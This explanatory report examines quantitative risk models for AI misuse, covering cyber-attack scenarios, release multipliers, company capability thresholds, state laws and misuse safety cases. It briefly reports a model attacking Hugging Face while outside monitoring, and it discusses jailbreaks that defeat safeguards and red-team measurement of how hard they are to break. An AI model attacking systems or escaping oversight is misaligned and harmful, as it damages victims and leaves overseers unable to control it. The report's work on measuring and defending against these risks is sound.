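Each *p* is the chance that an attacker completes a step after completing the earlier ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an attack on a company's network with seven uncertain steps. The chance of completing each step ranges from 50 to 90 per cent, but multiplying them gives only an 8.4 per cent chance of completing all seven.

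If an attacker has two independent routes to the same goal and needs only one to work, the probability of success is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that each route works. Two routes with a 30 per cent chance each give the attacker a 51 per cent chance overall. A risk model that leaves out the second route therefore underestimates the danger.

The risk that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it:

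Δ*E* = (*N* × *P* × *h* with AI) − (*N* × *P* × *h* without AI)

This difference is larger than a release's marginal risk if attackers already have other AI models, because marginal risk includes only the risk the release adds beyond what those models already pose.

### From a scenario to a simulation

The research group SaferAI published a general method in December 2025, together with a first application to hacking. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

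1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these values for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as scores on a standard test.
5. Ask experts how each value would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
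6. Draw a value at random from each expert's range, multiply the values together, and repeat this many times.

The last step, Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of possible annual losses, so the analyst can report how likely losses are to exceed a given amount.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Its indicators are Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies paid people to find.

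Expert time was the main constraint. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware against small companies, each expert had to supply 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others and revise them. The researchers therefore also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, which let them cover all nine scenarios. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

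### What the nine cyber models found

The AI of late 2025 raised expected annual losses in seven of the nine scenarios, compared with no AI. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. Losses rose much further in a hypothetical case where AI could solve every task in both tests. That case has partly come true, since leading models already solved about 93 per cent of Cybench by July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues.

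None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The formula multiplies the factors, so modest increases in several of them can produce a large increase in the expected loss. If AI raised each of the four by 20 per cent, the expected loss would slightly more than double. Murray and colleagues also found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped weak or strong attackers more.

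The expected loss fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the way the calculation handles uncertainty, because a narrower range can lower the expected loss even when the most likely value rises. One of the curves the researchers fitted has the mean (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the lowest value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. Suppose that ransom payments without AI range from 0 to $20 million and are most likely to be $1 million, which gives a mean of $4 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely payment to $1.2 million but narrows the range to $0.5–3 million, the mean drops to about $1.4 million.

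Both human and simulated experts assessed the small-company scenario, and their probability estimates differed by less than 6 per cent on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts often gave much lower estimates, by up to 70 per cent. These differences compounded, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times larger. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

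### One attack worked through

Anterola and colleagues use a simpler version of the method to compare ways of releasing a model. They divide cybercrime into ten categories, one of which is ransomware against large companies. Without AI, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50 per cent success rate and $4 million in harm per success:

50,000 × 0.50 × $4 million = $100 billion a year

They then assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 10 per cent more attempts, and that 60 per cent of these would succeed:

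5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The 60 per cent figure is the share of attempts in which Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated network. Anterola and colleagues chose the other values to illustrate the method, and they warn against using them for release decisions without independent checks. Small changes to the calculation show why such checks are needed.

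| Calculation | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| As published | $12 billion |
| Success rate from the seven-step product (8.4%) | $1.7 billion |
| Success rates compatible with six successes in ten attempts (26–88%) | $5.2–17.6 billion |
| Existing attackers also use AI, and their success rate rises from 50% to 60% | $32 billion |

The second row uses the paper's alternative estimate of the same success rate. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the sevenfold gap but do not resolve it. The lower estimate is also far below the 50 per cent that they assume for attackers without AI, so at least one of the two must be badly wrong. The 60 per cent is probably too high for real companies, because the simulated network had no active defenders. However, the last row shows that the published figure leaves out any help to people who were already attacking.

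Across all ten categories, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year. About $50 billion of this comes from common crimes such as phishing and would remain even if the model could never complete the simulated attack. Most of the total therefore does not depend on the hacking ability that made Mythos Preview worrying.

With a model at the level of GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts, the total is $55.9 billion. If attackers could already use GPT-5.5 freely, the marginal risk of releasing Mythos Preview would be the difference, $12 billion. (It is a coincidence that this equals the ransomware figure.)

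These totals exclude the benefits of AI for defenders. If defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from common crime, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion.

### Release conditions and the baseline

To compare types of release, Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a number for how much of the model's ability attackers can use. Public access through an API has a multiplier of 1. The table shows the effect on the ransomware example, and on the total for three estimates of annual cyber harm without AI.

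| Release condition | Multiplier for large-company ransomware | Added harm from that ransomware | Total, baseline $100 billion | Total, baseline $500 billion | Total, baseline $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $24 billion | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $12 billion | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
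| Trusted access | 0.009 | $108 million | $60 million | $320 million | $630 million |
| Developer's internal use | About 0 | About 0 | Under $10 million | Under $10 million | Under $10 million |

The baseline estimate of $500 billion comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who gave a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and global spending on computer security. By comparison, people reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many victims never report a crime, and the FBI's figure doesn't cover the whole world.

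The ten categories have to add up to the baseline, so doubling the baseline doubles every result. This changes the dollar amounts a great deal but not the order of the release conditions. Public access stays above $1 billion a year across the whole range, and trusted access stays below it.

The baseline also includes what companies spend on security, a flaw that scaling can't fix because this spending doesn't necessarily rise by 10 per cent when criminals make 10 per cent more attempts.

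The multipliers matter more to the choice between release conditions, and they have the least evidence behind them. Each one has the form

*s* = *A* × *C* × *T* × *D* + *L*

where *A* is the share of attackers who get access, *C* is the share of the model's ability that they can use, *T* is how heavily they can use it, *D* is the chance that they escape detection, and *L* covers leaks such as stolen accounts. Suppose one attacker in ten gets trusted access with the model's full ability, can use it 30 per cent as heavily as a public customer, and has a 30 per cent chance of escaping detection. With no leaks, the multiplier is 0.009, the same as in the table. If leaks then add just 0.01, it more than doubles.

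With the $500 billion baseline, trusted access would add more than $1 billion in harm if all its multipliers were a little over three times higher. A developer could measure some of the inputs by sending fake applicants through its checks. Anterola and colleagues assume that about 1 per cent of low-skilled attackers would get through. To support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need to test roughly 300 realistic fake applications and approve none of them. States are harder to keep out because they can pose as legitimate companies, and the researchers assume that nearly all of them would get access.

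The open-weight multiplier of 2 is also a guess, and it covers only one year, although people can keep using downloaded weights for much longer.

### Why biology has no figure

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties, and concluded that there was too little evidence to produce a number. Analysts of cybercrime can compare each factor with surveys, breach reports or test results. But there have been almost no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks in recent decades, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three factors, but they have no record of outcomes to check their estimates against.

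The existing tests don't fill the gap. A suitable test would cover the whole process, have independent support and leave room for models to improve. The 32-step network test comes fairly close for hacking, but Anterola and colleagues found nothing similar for biology. Models already do so well on planning questions that their scores provide little information, and few tests cover the later, practical stages.

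In Anthropic's trials with experts, access to Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores for written laboratory protocols by 1.82. Access to Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just under the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The trials were small, and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals. Doubling the score also doesn't necessarily double the chance of success, because a single critical error can ruin a protocol.

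AI help with planning can multiply the expected harm from attacks even when the physical stages remain difficult. Suppose a project has three stages, the first of which is planning, with chances of success of 20, 50 and 1 per cent, so that 0.1 per cent of attempts succeed. If AI raises the first chance to 80 per cent, 0.4 per cent of attempts succeed and expected harm quadruples. Anterola and colleagues argue that help with planning adds little to the risk as long as the physical stages remain difficult. They are right that the absolute chance of success stays low, but the proportional increase is small only if most attackers would have managed the planning anyway.

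The paper proposes a threshold based on experts' estimates for the hardest practical stages. It can't be used yet because nobody has collected those estimates in a form that different companies accept.

### The companies' thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a release. The table paraphrases the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

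| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Upper: significantly helps expert-backed teams do far more damage than COVID-19 | None |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work without people | High: removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
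| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

Google DeepMind's wording is closest to the expected-harm formula, but it gives no figure for "severe". OpenAI describes what the model can do, which testers can check more directly, but this doesn't show how much harm would follow. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that High ability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ability could open unprecedented ones.

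A model's measured risk also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological threats to that of the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. Because this baseline is fixed, small increases from successive models add up.

Companies often act because they can't rule out an ability. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, and Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 for the lower of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic has also found the wording of its upper threshold hard to apply. In April 2026 it wrote that, read literally, the threshold describes significant help that many models already give. It does not think this reading captures the risk it had in mind, and it expects to revise the text.

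Anthropic used to list hacking as a possible threshold but dropped the category in February 2026. Two months later, GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's High level for hacking, and OpenAI added safeguards and a trusted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated network, and Anthropic withheld it from the public even though it had no formal hacking threshold. A company can be cautious without a written threshold, but outsiders then have no commitment to hold it to.

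OpenAI's position has changed most since the July comparison. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its forthcoming Astra model. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The rating did not prevent a release, but it required stronger safeguards.

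OpenAI also decided that its framework was out of date. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023. OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and introduced monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing required. The model that attacked Hugging Face had not been under this monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated its abilities. A threshold can also fail if the developer doesn't realise that a model has reached it.

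Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum standard for hacking. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the 32-step attack, within a fixed computing budget, at a rate distinguishable from zero. They define this as the lower end of the confidence interval being above zero, to avoid reacting to a fluke. But with the kind of interval they chose, a single success always meets that test, so one lucky run would still trigger the requirement. If the lower end had to exceed 5 per cent, a model would need at least three successes in ten attempts. Mythos Preview would then trigger the requirement and GPT-5.5 would not.

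### The legal marks in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, which Anterola and colleagues give as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A release is not automatically illegal if a risk model predicts harm above this threshold. SB 53, for example, penalises a developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, so a developer that commits to less in its framework has fewer commitments it can be penalised for breaking.

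The $67.9 billion total is also hard to compare with the $1 billion mark, because the total adds up a year of mostly small crimes, while SB 53 refers to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

Only two of the ten attack categories in the calculation, attacks on critical infrastructure and strategic attacks on a whole country, have an average loss above $1 billion. In these two categories, public access to the model would add about 0.0026 successful attacks a year, or one every 380 years. Some attacks in other categories could also cost more than $1 billion, especially those that spread through a widely used software supplier. Still, the calculation predicts a large increase in ordinary crime and very little increase in single catastrophes.

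That reassuring result depends on the assumption that a model like Mythos Preview barely helps the most capable attackers. That assumption was already uncertain in July, and it is harder to defend for the Astra models, which have since broken into a much better-protected test network.

For biology, the laws set a far lower threshold than the companies do. An attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under both laws, but Anthropic's upper threshold concerns damage far beyond that of a pandemic. A developer that watched only for the largest disasters could miss a model that made smaller disasters more likely.

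### Green, yellow and red zones for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.AI sort open-weight releases into three zones in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people have altered | Release the weights, with documentation and some monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protective measures | Release in stages, give access to approved users, or host the model while deciding about the weights |
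| Red | The model has crossed a line for unacceptable harm | Suspend the release and reassess |

The developer chooses a zone by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The framework provides no formula for combining these factors, so two developers could put the same model in different zones without either making an error that an outsider could identify.

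Concordia AI and Z.AI want a lower capability threshold for open weights, because the developer has to account for hostile fine-tuning and can't rely on account bans or filters after release.

The multipliers from Anterola and colleagues give a rough size for this adjustment. With the $500 billion baseline, their total for open weights is about 3.5 times their total for a public interface with filters. If society would accept the same harm from either release, the open-weight model's underlying danger could be at most about 29 per cent of the hosted model's.

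The yellow zone is hard to apply to a model that will eventually have open weights, because the protections from the earlier stages end once the weights are public. A staged release like that of GLM-5.3 fits the framework only if, by the last stage, there is a good reason to move the model to green, such as reassuring test results or fixes to vulnerable software. A two-week delay like Z.ai's isn't enough by itself.

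The framework also recommends lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones. This saves effort on models that add little risk, but the standard loosens as closed models improve. The same model could require intensive testing in April but only lighter checks in December. The change is justified only if attackers can use the better closed models or defenders have had time to prepare.

### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

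A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power companies write them for regulators. For AI misuse, the central claim might be that a hosted model, with its safeguards, adds less than a stated amount of expected harm.

Clymer and colleagues worked through a hypothetical example in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). The developer first hires testers to defeat its safeguards and records how much effort this takes. It then estimates how many would-be attackers would make that effort, and uses the answer in a model of expected harm. In a simplified form,

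added harm = *N* × *S*(*e*) × (*P* with AI − *P* without AI) × *h*

where *e* is the effort needed to defeat the safeguards and *S*(*e*) is the share of attackers willing to make it. Suppose there are 200 attempts a year, AI raises the chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent, and each success costs $100 million. All the figures below are invented.

| Effort to defeat the safeguards | Share who persist | Added harm a year |
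|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $400 million |
| 50 hours | 15% | $60 million |
| 1 hour, after somebody publishes a universal jailbreak | 90% | $360 million |

The last row shows why a developer can't rely on a safety case written once. It has to keep testing and know how quickly it can fix a new jailbreak. If it fixed this one within a week, the extra harm would be about $6 million, compared with $300 million if the jailbreak went unfixed for a year.

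Testers can measure *e* fairly well, but nobody has good data on *S*(*e*). Attackers who give up after an hour may be the least dangerous. If AI raised the success rate of the persistent 15 per cent by 10 percentage points instead of 2, the added harm in the second row would be $300 million, and the safeguards would have prevented only about half of the harm despite stopping 85 per cent of the attackers.

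The method suits hosted models much better than open-weight models, because once someone shares an altered copy of an open-weight model, everyone else can use it with almost no effort.

A long argument also needs very strong evidence for each of its parts. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims, and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent. Each claim would have to be about 99.5 per cent likely to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Murray and colleagues note that their method partly shares this difficulty, but they think risk models and safety cases work well together, because a risk model can supply evidence that the developer has considered the main routes to harm.

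Companies have started to adopt safety cases, though so far with modest claims. In September 2026, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The paper's guidelines cover the risks of training a model, such as misaligned behaviour, and don't address misuse by customers.

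### False precision and visible assumptions

A figure such as $67.9 billion looks more precise than its inputs justify. If each of the formula's three inputs could be off by a factor of three, their product could easily be off by a factor of nearly seven even if the errors are independent, and by a factor of 27 if they all go in the same direction. Murray and colleagues carry this uncertainty through their simulations. Anterola and colleagues currently give single values, with a separate check on the baseline, and plan to include the uncertainty later.

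Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where American regulators require catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Aviation shows what a numerical limit can achieve, but a similar limit would be harder to apply to AI. Aircraft have standard parts, long service records and investigators who study every crash, while AI models change every few months and people who misuse them try to avoid leaving records.

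Describing risk in words instead of numbers doesn't remove these difficulties. A developer that calls a risk "not significant" has also made assumptions about attackers, success rates and damage, but nobody else can inspect them. Published numbers let other people find mistakes. Readers can see the two incompatible success rates for ransomware only because Anterola and colleagues published both. Their baseline also implies about seven successful attacks a year without AI in the two categories whose average loss exceeds $1 billion. Historians of computer crime can check that figure against known incidents, and the researchers can correct it if it is far too high.

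The comparison between release conditions is more useful than any single total, because an error in the baseline affects every row equally. Errors in the multipliers do not cancel out, and a developer that wants to publish its weights has a reason to choose low ones. Regulators should ask for the range behind each multiplier and have it tested by someone with no stake in the release.
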